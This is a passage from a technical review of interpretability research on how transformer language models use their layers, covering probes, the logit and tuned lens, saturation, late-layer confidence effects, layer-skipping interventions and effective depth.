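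These were small models trained on one narrow task, so the result doesn't refute the four stages in Llama-3-8B. It does show that probe results can form an orderly sequence even when the network computes its answer another way. Yan acknowledges that the addition study is purely correlational and names activation patching as the next step.

Solvability plateaus look alike in different models, but pushing hidden states along the probes' directions doesn't change behavior in all of them. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, this push at layer 18 made the model call problems unsolvable more often. Without restricting where the push was applied, the model also called up to 60–80% of solvable problems unsolvable, compared with 1% normally. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B, the same procedure shifted the probes' readings as intended but had no detectable effect on how often the models called a problem unsolvable.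 The peak at layer 16 therefore isn't evidence of which layer determines whether Llama attempts a problem, though Llama may still use solvability information along another direction that correlates with the probe's.

The layer where a probe works best may be the wrong layer to intervene on. Huang and colleagues estimated that pushing the hidden states at layer 6 of Llama and layer 1 of Qwen would do the most to keep the ethical reasoning consistent, while probes worked best at layers 63 and 17, respectively. The estimate is rough because they changed stored hidden states and applied a probe at the same layer, without running the rest of the model.

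*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) tests the gap more directly. It introduces ExpertCollab, a collection of conversations about research planning between characters played by models at four levels of expertise. No one states their expertise, so the model has to infer its partner's level gradually. Probe accuracy for expertise was highest in the early layers and fell to near chance before the midpoint of the network. An explicitly stated attribute stayed readable throughout the network, so the loss was specific to the inferred one.

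The researchers then transplanted the difference between a more and a less expert partner into the hidden states at various layers and measured the change in a fixed readout near the top. At the layer where expertise was most readable, the transplant barely moved the readout. Past the midpoint, where a linear probe could hardly detect expertise, nearly the whole difference reached the readout, an effect more than ten times as large. Some advantage for later layers is expected, because fewer layers remain to alter the change before it reaches the readout. The experiment also covers only one model and synthetic conversations, and it measures an internal state rather than the text that the model writes.

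## Reading the model's prediction at each layer

Unlike probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens need no labeled data. They convert a hidden state at any layer into a ranking of next tokens, so researchers can follow how the model's own prediction develops from layer to layer.

### From a hidden state to a ranking of tokens

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and we want the prediction after layer 20 of a 32-layer model. We run the model, save the hidden state at "is" after layer 20, and apply the steps that normally follow layer 32. The final normalisation rescales the state, the output matrix $W_U$ gives every token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a toy model with two-dimensional states and a three-token vocabulary, let the rescaled state be (2, 1), and let the rows of $W_U$ be (1.5, 1) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "France" and (0.5, 0) for "the".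 The scores are 4, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%.

In a normal run, every layer from $l$ to the last, $L$, would add an update $F_k$ before the output step:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L} F_k\big)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero. But these updates don't average to zero over many texts, so the model may rely on their average as a constant that the lens leaves out. This problem is separate from the mismatch in how layers arrange information.

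The tuned lens corrects both problems with a trained map for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ represents the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_l$ converts the layer's arrangement into the one the output step uses. Training adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to match the lens's distribution as closely as possible to the model's final one. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next token, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about the text that the model doesn't express.

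*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* also tests whether the lens relies on features that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a small open model, the researchers found the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions from the model as it ran. Directions with a larger effect on the lens's output also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

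### Why early-layer readings can mislead

The logit lens is least reliable in the lower layers. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, two older open models, its top token was often just the input token. It also favours some tokens whatever the text. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average token probabilities differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the far larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

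Applying the lens to a single block's output can hide what that block does. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studied prompts like the one about France in GPT-2 Small, whose layers it numbers from 0 to 11. When applied to the output of layer 10's feed-forward block, the lens gave both the country and its capital a probability of zero. Yet adding that output to the residual stream moved the capital above the country. The output was almost at right angles to both tokens' vectors, but it had a small component pointing from the country towards the capital, which was enough to reverse their order.

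The tuned lens carries a different risk. If a hidden state held no information about the next token, the trained lens would output the average of the model's final predictions, in which a very common token such as "the" would rank first. So when the lens's top prediction at an early layer is "the", the hidden state may lack information that the lens can use.

### Saturation events and the order in which tokens settle

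Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) introduced the saturation event in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. It is an update that moves the model's eventual top token into first place, where it stays through the last layer. They analysed 1,579 such events from feed-forward blocks before the last layer of a 24-layer GPT-2, using 2,000 Wikipedia examples.

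Saturation, the point after which a model's top prediction stops changing, may come before the last layer but still be late. Geva and colleagues used the most active feed-forward vectors in a 16-layer model to predict when saturation had occurred, and stopped the computation there. The early prediction matched the full model's 94.1% of the time, but stopping early skipped only 3.2 layers on average.

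The choice of lens also affects which examples appear to saturate early. For Pythia 12B, the tuned lens study compared each example's saturation depth with how late in training the model's answer to it stopped changing. With the tuned lens, examples learned later tended to saturate at deeper layers on all 11 reported tasks, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the correlation was negative on two of the tasks, including −0.34 on one that asks whether two questions mean the same thing.

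Layers after saturation can still reorder the tokens ranked below the first choice. In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) therefore extended the definition of saturation to lower ranks, so that the $k$-th choice settles at the layer after which the same token stays in $k$-th place. They applied the logit lens to the 48-layer GPT2-XL on 60,000 tokens of news text and kept only the positions where the first choice settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the top five choices settled in order of rank, starting with the first.

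This order is only a tendency. About 59% of token pairs settled in the expected order, which corresponds to an average strict rank correlation of 0.187 on a scale from −1 to 1. This measure counts two tokens that settle at the same layer as a disagreement.

Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model fixes one rank at a time, each as a separate task. To test this, they trained a classifier to tell from a single hidden state which of the five ranks the model was fixing. It was right 91.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They balanced the data so that the classifier couldn't succeed by recognising the layer.

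They then repeated the experiments on an untrained GPT2-XL with random weights and found a weaker form of the same pattern. Tokens tended to settle in order down to the fourth choice, with a rank correlation of 0.082, which means about 54% of pairs were in the expected order. The classifier had to tell apart three choices instead of five, so chance was 33.3%, and it reached 86.1%. That is 79% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 89% for the trained model. A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, so neither the order nor the classifier's success shows that training produced a step-by-step procedure. Training may strengthen the order, but they attribute the phenomenon itself to the architecture.

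The wider gaps between scores at the top of a ranking could explain much of it. If the scores of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens were independent draws from a bell curve, the gap between first and second place would average about twice the gap between second and third, and three times the gap between third and fourth. Small updates from later layers would then keep changing the lower places for longer, even if the model had no mechanism for settling one rank at a time. The data split may also have helped the classifier. States of the same token at neighbouring layers are similar and often share a label, and the study doesn't mention keeping them together when splitting the training and test data.

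An intervention gives only limited further support. The researchers chose two positions with the same final prediction but different saturation layers, and copied a hidden state from the position that saturated earlier into the other. The prediction often became fixed at the layer that received the state if the state came from the saturation layer or later, but almost never if it came from an earlier layer. However, a state from saturation onward already ranks the shared prediction first, which could produce this effect even if the state carries no signal to start on the next rank.

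There is better evidence that the lower ranks matter for the output. When GPT2-XL's top-ranked token was wrong, its second-ranked token was right 32.0% of the time if that token had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17.1% of the time if it settled only in the last layer. A method that tracks only the top token would miss this difference, though some of it may come from easier texts.

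### Guess-then-refine

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to study the layers before saturation in four models, the newest of which is Llama3-8B. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens accounted for more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. By the last layer, about 80% of those early predictions had changed. In this pattern, which they call "guess-then-refine", early layers predict common tokens and later layers replace them with tokens that fit the context.

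The tuned lens itself could produce the first half of this pattern, since it outputs common tokens whenever a state is uninformative. With the logit lens, tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate the early layers instead, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to the logit lens failing there. To check the tuned lens, they retrained it with the weight of "the" in the training objective cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. They also point out that frequent tokens dominate only the early layers, even though they trained the lens the same way for every layer.

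These checks support the conclusion that early states contain little usable information about the next token. They don't show that the early layers predict "the", because the model doesn't use the lens's trained map when it runs.

The first of their three case studies covers tasks with fixed answer options, such as MMLU (the letters A to D) and a sentiment task ("positive" or "negative"). The valid options rose to the top ranks within roughly the first half of the network. In the later layers of Pythia-6.9B, the leading MMLU option kept changing, while on the sentiment task "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer. Activation patching, which doesn't rely on the lens, also points to two phases. The researchers took the final-position state from a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer of an MMLU prompt. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter when they did this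 in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one.

The patching result shows when the type of answer becomes fixed at that position, but it doesn't establish Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that the later layers reason about which option is correct. In Llama3-8B, the lens also failed to predict the layer at which the patching result changed. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to "neutral", which ranked in the top two in the middle layers even though it isn't an option in the task.

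The second case study examines factual answers of several tokens, such as "New York City". In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, the first token of a three-token answer became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the model receives the earlier ones as input, as when "City" follows "New York". Single-token answers became the top-ranked prediction at about layer 15. These figures cover only correct answers. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers than single-token ones.

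In the third, Gupta and colleagues sorted predicted tokens by part of speech. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at about layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. They interpret this as easier tokens needing fewer layers. But the lens is biased toward common tokens, so "the" will rank first in an early layer whether or not the model has used the context. Measuring the layer after which a token stays in first place gives the same order, but it has the same problem, because "the" can rank first by default and stay there when it turns out to be right.

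### Four proposed stages

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combines lens readings with other measurements to divide the whole network into stages. It covers 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2.

| Stage | Approximate location | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join neighbouring tokens into words and names |
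| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features of meaning from the context |
| Prediction ensembling | From the midpoint to about 90% of depth | Turn these features into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last 10% or so | Remove leftover features and narrow the distribution |

The evidence for detokenization comes mainly from attention. Early layers attend disproportionately to the few tokens just before the current one. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier pieces of a long word, such as "refurbishments", to its last piece. Deleting the first layer also ruins the output of every model tested.

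To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, as with "bank" in "river bank" and "robbed bank". The probes' accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell. In the first half of the network, the logit lens still spread probability over many tokens, so the meaning was readable before the lens showed a clear prediction.

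From around the midpoint, the lens's distribution narrows and approaches the model's final distribution. Prediction neurons, the study's term for neurons that strongly raise the scores of a small set of tokens, also begin to appear there and are most common about 85% of the way through the layers. To test whether these neurons work together, the researchers probed 32 neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons outperformed those on single neurons and sometimes the model's own predictions. As with other probing results, this doesn't show that the model combines the neurons the way the probes do.

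In the last layers, suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The feed-forward blocks also add larger vectors there, and the output distribution narrows further. When the researchers ran a five-layer block from the model's later half twice, the final distribution became even narrower, which is consistent with these layers sharpening the prediction.

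The boundary between the second and third stages is the least certain. It depends partly on logit lens readings from the first half of the network, where the lens is least reliable, so a broad distribution there may reflect errors in the lens as well as uncertainty in the model's prediction. The tuned lens ranks determiners highest as early as about layer 5 of 32. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate, and say that several stages may occur in one layer and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

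### How the last layers change confidence

The last layers sharpen predictions on average over ordinary text, but in particular cases they can make a correct prediction less likely. Geva and colleagues found that in the last two layers of the 24-layer GPT-2, some of the strongest feed-forward updates sharply lower the leading token's score. Another group of vectors in the upper layers promotes rare tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that these vectors pass the prediction on without changing the top tokens.

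Lv and colleagues traced a similar drop in GPT-2 Small's predictions of capital cities. The capital's probability overtook the country's in layer 10 and then fell in the final layer. Most attention heads in that layer attended to the first token of the prompt and copied common tokens such as "and" or "the" from there into the final position. The feed-forward block then moved the state towards an average of all tokens, weighted by how often they occur. When the researchers blocked the copying and subtracted the feed-forward block's shift, the capital's probability in the output rose from 5.5% to 25.9%. Merullo and colleagues had earlier described the final layers as a saturation phase because the capital kept its top rank there, but a token can keep its rank while its probability falls.

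Lv and colleagues call this an "anti-overconfidence" mechanism, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. They also saw the suppression in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2 7B, but they tested their explanation of the feed-forward block only in GPT-2 models and describe it as anecdotal. The lower probability may also be appropriate, because ordinary text often continues "The capital of France is" with a word such as "not" or "a" instead of "Paris". The final drop was smaller when the prompt included examples showing that the answer should be the name of a city.

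Entropy neurons change the model's confidence while leaving its ranking of tokens almost unchanged. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines these neurons, which are in the last feed-forward block. They write large vectors in directions that contribute little to any token's score through the output matrix, but these vectors make the hidden state longer. The final normalisation then divides the whole state by a larger number, so every score shrinks. In the toy example, doubling the divisor halves the scores to 2, 1.5 and 0.5. "Paris" stays first, but its probability falls from 70.5% to 54.7%.

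Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by setting a neuron's activation to its average value, once letting the normalisation's divisor change in response and once holding it fixed. Holding the divisor fixed made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect on the model's loss, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found such neurons in models up to LLaMA2 7B. When a text repeats an earlier passage, these neurons lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't.

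The study also describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the output distribution towards or away from the token frequencies in general text, which models tend to predict when uncertain. A prediction can therefore saturate well before the last layer while its probability keeps changing. This matters whenever a system samples from the distribution instead of always taking the top token.

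### Correct answers that the last layers overturn

The final layers can also change which answer has the highest probability. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples followed by a new item to classify. In the misleading version, they swapped the labels consistently, for instance by marking every positive sentence as negative. They used the logit lens to compare the labels' probabilities at each layer.

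In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, prompts with correct labels and prompts with swapped labels gave similar accuracy up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones. With swapped labels, the prediction read after layer 16 was right 47.7% of the time, averaged over 14 data sets, compared with 37.4% for the full model. With correct labels, the later layers raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Halawi and colleagues call the drop in accuracy with swapped labels "overthinking".

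Most of the late layers' harm to accuracy on misleading prompts came from attention. Leaving out only the attention heads after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy on these prompts to 47.6%, while leaving out only the feed-forward blocks raised it to 38.0%. Five late heads attended to the labels of similar earlier examples and copied them. Removing these heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and misleading prompts, with almost no loss on correct ones.

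The size of the effect varies between models. Stopping early raised accuracy by 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. In Llama2-7B, however, the prediction read after layer 19 beat the full model's on all 14 data sets. The tuned lens gave similar results for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens works poorly, so the effect isn't just an artifact of the logit lens.

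An answer can also disappear for reasons unrelated to misleading examples, as Phi-4-Reasoning's often did in the family-relation stories. In GPT-J, the late layers made answers less accurate by the true labels but brought them closer to the rule demonstrated in the prompt. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the wrong label that the examples called for, rather than choosing at random.

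## Disturbing layers to see what depends on them

Halawi and colleagues had to remove attention heads and measure the change to trace many of GPT-J's late errors to attention. Csordás and colleagues used the same approach on whole layers, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. In that model, the upper layers matter for the current prediction but hardly for later tokens. Other groups found much the same in smaller models. Arithmetic, retrieval from long prompts and a few individual models are exceptions to this pattern.

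### What each layer adds to the stream

A layer's contribution is the sum of its attention and feed-forward outputs, $a_l + m_l$, which equals $h_{l+1} - h_l$. Csordás and colleagues compare its length with that of the residual stream it joins:

$$r_l = \frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

If the stream has length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 2, the ratio is 0.2. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the layers, drops sharply around the middle, most steeply for attention, and rises again in the last few layers.

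Any model of this design should show some decline. Each block receives an input of standard size, so at the start of training all blocks write vectors of about the same length while the stream keeps growing. If every layer added an independent vector of length 1, the stream would have length $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ layers, and the ratio would be about 0.22 at layer 20, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. This decline is smooth, so the stream's growth alone doesn't explain a flat first half followed by a sudden drop. Training could make later layers write longer vectors, but most developers use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which discourages this.

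The direction of the contribution also changes near the middle. Csordás and colleagues measure it by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a_l + m_l,\, h_l) = \frac{(a_l + m_l)\cdot h_l}{\|a_l + m_l\|\,\|h_l\|}$$

A positive value means the layer strengthens what is already in the stream, a negative value means it erases some of it, and a value near zero means it writes something new. The first layer scores near zero, which fits a layer that mostly gathers context from neighbouring tokens. The layers just after it score positive, but most of the first half is negative. The sign flips around the middle, and the later layers mainly strengthen existing content.

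Csordás and colleagues point out that new content doesn't show up in this measure if a layer also erases or strengthens something. Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (−1, 3). The cosine is −0.32, which looks like mild erasure, although most of what the layer wrote is new. Models also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap, and we can't tell from a single angle which of them changed. The sign flip is a reason to look for a change of function at that depth, but experiments that alter the computation are needed to support that interpretation.

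### Skipping one layer at a time

To score the effect of skipping a layer, Csordás and colleagues compare what each later layer $l$ adds in the normal run, with hidden states $h_l$, and in the run with the skip, with states $\bar h_l$:

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

If a later layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) when an earlier layer is skipped, the difference has length 1 and the original contribution has length 5, so the score is 0.2. The final score is the highest over all positions and prompts. The effect on the output is the length of the difference between the next-token probability vectors with and without the skip.

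Skipping a layer at every position strongly affected what later layers added if the layer was in the first half of the model, but only weakly if it was in the second half. The late layers still matter for the current prediction, but they seem to contribute to it without building much on one another.

In the variant that measures only later positions, skipping a layer in the second half barely changed the later layers' contributions or the output. A few layers at the very top were exceptions, and the study doesn't explain why.

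The architecture's limit on what upper layers can pass to other positions only partly explains this. The limit is tight near the top of the stack, but in Llama 3.1 70B, layer 45 of 80 still has 35 layers above it whose attention could read its output. Those layers make little use of it. If this holds during ordinary writing, a plan that first forms in a late layer would have trouble influencing later words.

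Logit lens readings change at roughly the depth where the influence on later tokens fades and the cosine changes sign. Their distance from the final distribution starts to fall, and their top five tokens start to overlap more with the final top five. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the distribution for the current token. The lens is less reliable in lower layers, so the timing would be weak evidence on its own, but it matches the result of an intervention that doesn't use the lens.

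Another variant tests which layers build directly on each other. The researchers subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, rather than letting the effect of a skip spread. At later token positions, only a few scattered pairs of layers stood out, some far apart in the stack. Induction heads would produce this pattern, since they involve one attention head using the output of an earlier one to continue a repeated passage.

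The contrast between current and later tokens also appears in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and in the instruction-tuned 70B model. It is weaker in Qwen 3, and the final version of the paper by Csordás and colleagues adds OLMo 2, an open model family. Qwen 3 32B differs most from the other models. Its late layers have little effect on later positions, as in the others, but its early layers also hardly use each other's output from earlier positions. Information starts to move between positions around layer 40 of 64, well past the midpoint, and a single layer moves most of it.

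Most of these results come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Each score is the largest effect at any position, so a low score means that no position in those ten problems showed a large effect. But one unusual token can produce a high score, so the plots may exaggerate how much a typical token depends on the early layers. Ten problems can also easily miss rare uses of a layer. If a late layer affected later tokens in one problem out of 50, a random sample of ten would miss it 82% of the time.

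### When other layers compensate

As with patching, skipping a layer could also have a small effect because a backup component has taken over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such compensation between whole attention layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed individual attention heads in models from several families and of several sizes, and found compensation on general text as well. It was incomplete and varied from prompt to prompt, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. Part of it came from the final normalisation, which rescales what remains in the residual stream.

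Self-repair probably doesn't explain why late layers have little effect on later tokens. A layer that compensates has to add something different from what it normally adds, and this would show up in the contribution score. At later positions, neither the contributions nor the output changed much. *The Hydra Effect* also found that removing one attention layer affected only a few later layers, which is consistent with the layers being loosely connected.

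Duplicated work is harder to rule out. If two late layers wrote the same information for later tokens, skipping only one would change little, so both would look unimportant. Researchers have to disable many layers at once to test for this.

### Noise, frozen states and swapped countries

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) had already disturbed hidden states in four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters: Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B and Llemma-7B, which specialises in mathematics. They disturbed the hidden states of all earlier tokens from some layer $k$ upward and left the current token alone.

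The noise experiment tested whether the layers above $k$ still need the content of earlier tokens. It replaced each earlier token's state after layer $k$ with a random vector of the same length, or shuffled the numbers in the state, and then ran the remaining layers. The freeze experiment tested only whether those tokens need further processing, by having all layers above $k$ read the states that the tokens had at layer $k$. A third experiment left out the attention blocks in all layers above $k$.

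| Task | Freezing earlier tokens | Noise in earlier tokens | No attention in upper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | No loss from about halfway | No loss in roughly the top 30% | Similar to noise |
| One-digit arithmetic (Llemma) | No loss from about halfway | No loss only in the top 10% | Chance level |
| Finding an answer in a paragraph (SQuAD) | No loss from about layer 20 (Llama2), 25 (Yi) or 30 (Mistral) | Full recovery only in Llama2 | Similar to noise |
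| Summarising news articles | No loss near the top in Llama2 and Yi, slight loss in Mistral | Full recovery only in Yi | Similar to noise |

The capitals task usually had a critical layer. Disturbing the earlier tokens at or below that layer reduced accuracy almost to chance, while disturbing them above it had much less effect. The critical layer ranged from layer 8 of 32 for freezing in Llama2-7B to layer 25 for shuffling in Yi-6B. Results were more mixed on the tasks with longer texts, perhaps because a model that copies an answer or writes a summary has to return to the text for each new word.

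Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also took the question "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the hidden state at "Italy" with the state at "France" from the same layer of another prompt. In the lower layers, this changed the answer to "Paris". In the top third, the models still answered "Rome", so the final position must already have received what it needed from "Italy". This result is easier to interpret than the response to random vectors because the inserted state comes from a normal run of the same model.

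Arithmetic is the most important exception. Llemma solved about 80% of problems with two numbers, such as "1+2=", and about 50% of those with three. Freezing the earlier tokens from layer 16 on did not reduce accuracy, but leaving out the upper attention blocks reduced it to chance in every case. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token matters in such a problem, so the model has to keep using attention all the way up. Together, the two results imply that the late layers still need attention to the numbers, but can use their representations from halfway up the model, without further processing at the numbers' own positions.

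Losing information from earlier tokens can't fully explain the collapse, though. In the top 10% of layers, replacing the content of those tokens with noise had no effect, so the model didn't need it there. Yet removing attention from the same layers still caused a collapse. Removing an attention block also removes the information it passes on from the current token, and possibly a roughly constant vector that later layers rely on.

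### Skipping the upper layers for the prompt

Csordás and colleagues measured changes in vectors and probabilities on a fixed text, which does not show whether the model could still solve the problems. *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests an efficiency method that skips the last third of the layers for every prompt token except the final one. The final prompt token and all generated tokens use the full model. A model normally processes the whole prompt and then generates one token at a time. For each token, every layer stores a key, which later tokens use to score it, and a value, which they read from it. The method computes the skipped layers' keys and values from the state that entered the first skipped layer.

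Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then solved 77.3% of GSM8K problems, compared with 79.7% normally. Its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, fell from 68.3% to 64.6%. Permanently removing a quarter of the layers for all tokens reduced its GSM8K score to 0.4%, although that method used a different rule to select layers.

A model can skip its late layers for thousands of prompt tokens and still need them for the final one, where the answer starts. He et al. tested Qwen3-VL-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several documents. The model scored 63.1 when every prompt token except the final one skipped the last third of the layers, and 11.5 when the final token skipped them too. On GSM8K, the same change lowered the score by only three points, probably because the model writes many more tokens there before it answers, all using every layer.

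The evidence for these results is stronger for the last third of the layers than for the whole upper half. When prompt tokens skipped the upper half of Qwen3-VL-8B, its GSM8K score fell only from 81.5% to 78.5%, but its HotpotQA score fell from 65.5 to 34.7. For questions that require combining several documents, layers just above the midpoint may still compute information that later tokens need, even though removing those layers one at a time has little effect.

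Johnston and Smith (2026), in *RidgeFill*, retested the method on prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens that required the model to find specific items. Skipping the last third of the layers for the prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 99.8 to 94.1, while Qwen3-8B's stayed at 98.7. In a harsher test on Qwen3-8B, they skipped everything from layer 13 of 36 for all but the last 4,096 prompt tokens and passed copies of the layer-13 state to the layers above. The loss on words that the model couldn't copy from earlier text rose by only 0.026 nats per token, or less than 3% in perplexity, but the retrieval score fell to 44.0. An average over all tokens can mislead because few words depend on a distant detail, so a model can lose most such details with little effect on its average loss.

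### States the model never normally has

An intervention can do damage just because it puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that interventions commonly produce such states, even when every inserted number comes from a real run. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1, and two of them are (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). Copying the second coordinate of the second state into the first gives (0.9, 0.9), which has length 1.27 and lies outside the circle. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that patching results also include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and inserted states.

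Johnston and Smith's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B give an idea of how large this problem can be. They again skipped the normal computation from layer 20 of 32 upward for all but the last 4,096 prompt tokens. When every upper layer received a copy of the layer-20 state, the loss rose by 0.406 nats. When each received a linear prediction of its usual input, fitted in advance on other text, the loss rose by only 0.030. The same layers were skipped both times, so most of the damage from the copies came from their unfamiliar form. At the skipped positions, a fixed linear map could replace nearly everything that the upper 12 layers normally do for later tokens. This no longer worked when the skipping began at layer 12, where the predicted inputs raised the loss by 1.006 nats, compared with 0.505 for the copies.

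A model can also adapt to a disturbance if it is trained with it. When He and colleagues withheld all the prompt's keys and values from the last third of the layers, Qwen3-VL-8B solved only 2% of GSM8K problems. But in *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026), Oh, Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B while hiding the prompt from the top 8 of 32 layers, except for the marker that opens the text. The model averaged 51.2 across 11 benchmarks, against 51.4 for a model with the same fine-tuning and full access. Hiding the opening marker as well lowered the average to 49.1, although the marker carries no information about the question.

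The two experiments used different models and affected different shares of the layers, so they don't measure exactly how much training helps. They do show that a collapse in performance right after an intervention doesn't prove the missing information was essential. Mathematics was again sensitive, with scores dropping sharply when Oh and colleagues hid the prompt from the upper 16 layers.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a large model designed with a similar division. It has 40 layers, and most prompt tokens go through only the lower 20 in full. The upper 20 attend to distant text using keys and values computed from the lower half's output. They still have their own attention to nearby tokens, so even in this design the upper half isn't cut off from the text.

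Together, the evidence suggests that in most of the models tested, later tokens need little from the upper third of the layers at earlier positions beyond what a simple transformation of middle-layer states can supply. The upper layers at the current position still do necessary work, which in some tasks includes reading the prompt. The arithmetic results indicate that these layers do more than polish a finished answer.

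### Do larger models use more of their depth?

If only part of the stack does work that later computation builds on, a deeper model might use its extra layers for new steps or spread the same steps more thinly. Csordás and colleagues tested this by predicting the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They trained a separate linear map $f$ for every pair of layers, 1,344 in all, and measured the relative error:

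$$\frac{\|h^{\text{14B}}_l - f(h^{\text{1.5B}}_m)\|}{\|h^{\text{14B}}_l\|}$$

Layers at the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 14 of the small model would correspond to about layer 24 of the large one. Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

The matching pattern alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Both models start from the current token and end with a prediction of the next one, so their states would probably line up by relative depth even if the larger model did extra work. That extra work would be in the part of the state that the map fails to predict, and finding the best match for each layer doesn't measure how large that part is. The experiment also covers only one pair of models.

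In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) compared four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and summarized the earlier curves as numbers. They define effective depth in three ways: the layer where the cosine changes from negative to positive, the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, or the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. The table gives each measure as a share of total depth, for base models on GSM8K. The two smallest models are versions trained further on mathematics.

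| Model | Layers | Cosine turns positive | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays roughly constant as models grow, so larger models have more of both effective and ineffective layers. The results are uneven and support only a loose version of this claim. The cosine ratio on GSM8K ranges from 0.43 to 0.73, and all three measures are higher in the 32B model than in the 1.5B model. The choice of measure matters more than model size. In the 14B model, effective depth is 0.65 by the cosine measure and 0.96 by the overlap measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures, especially those based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable. In one 1.5B model, the KL divergence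 halved at layer 1 on GSM8K and at layer 24 on a set of competition problems.

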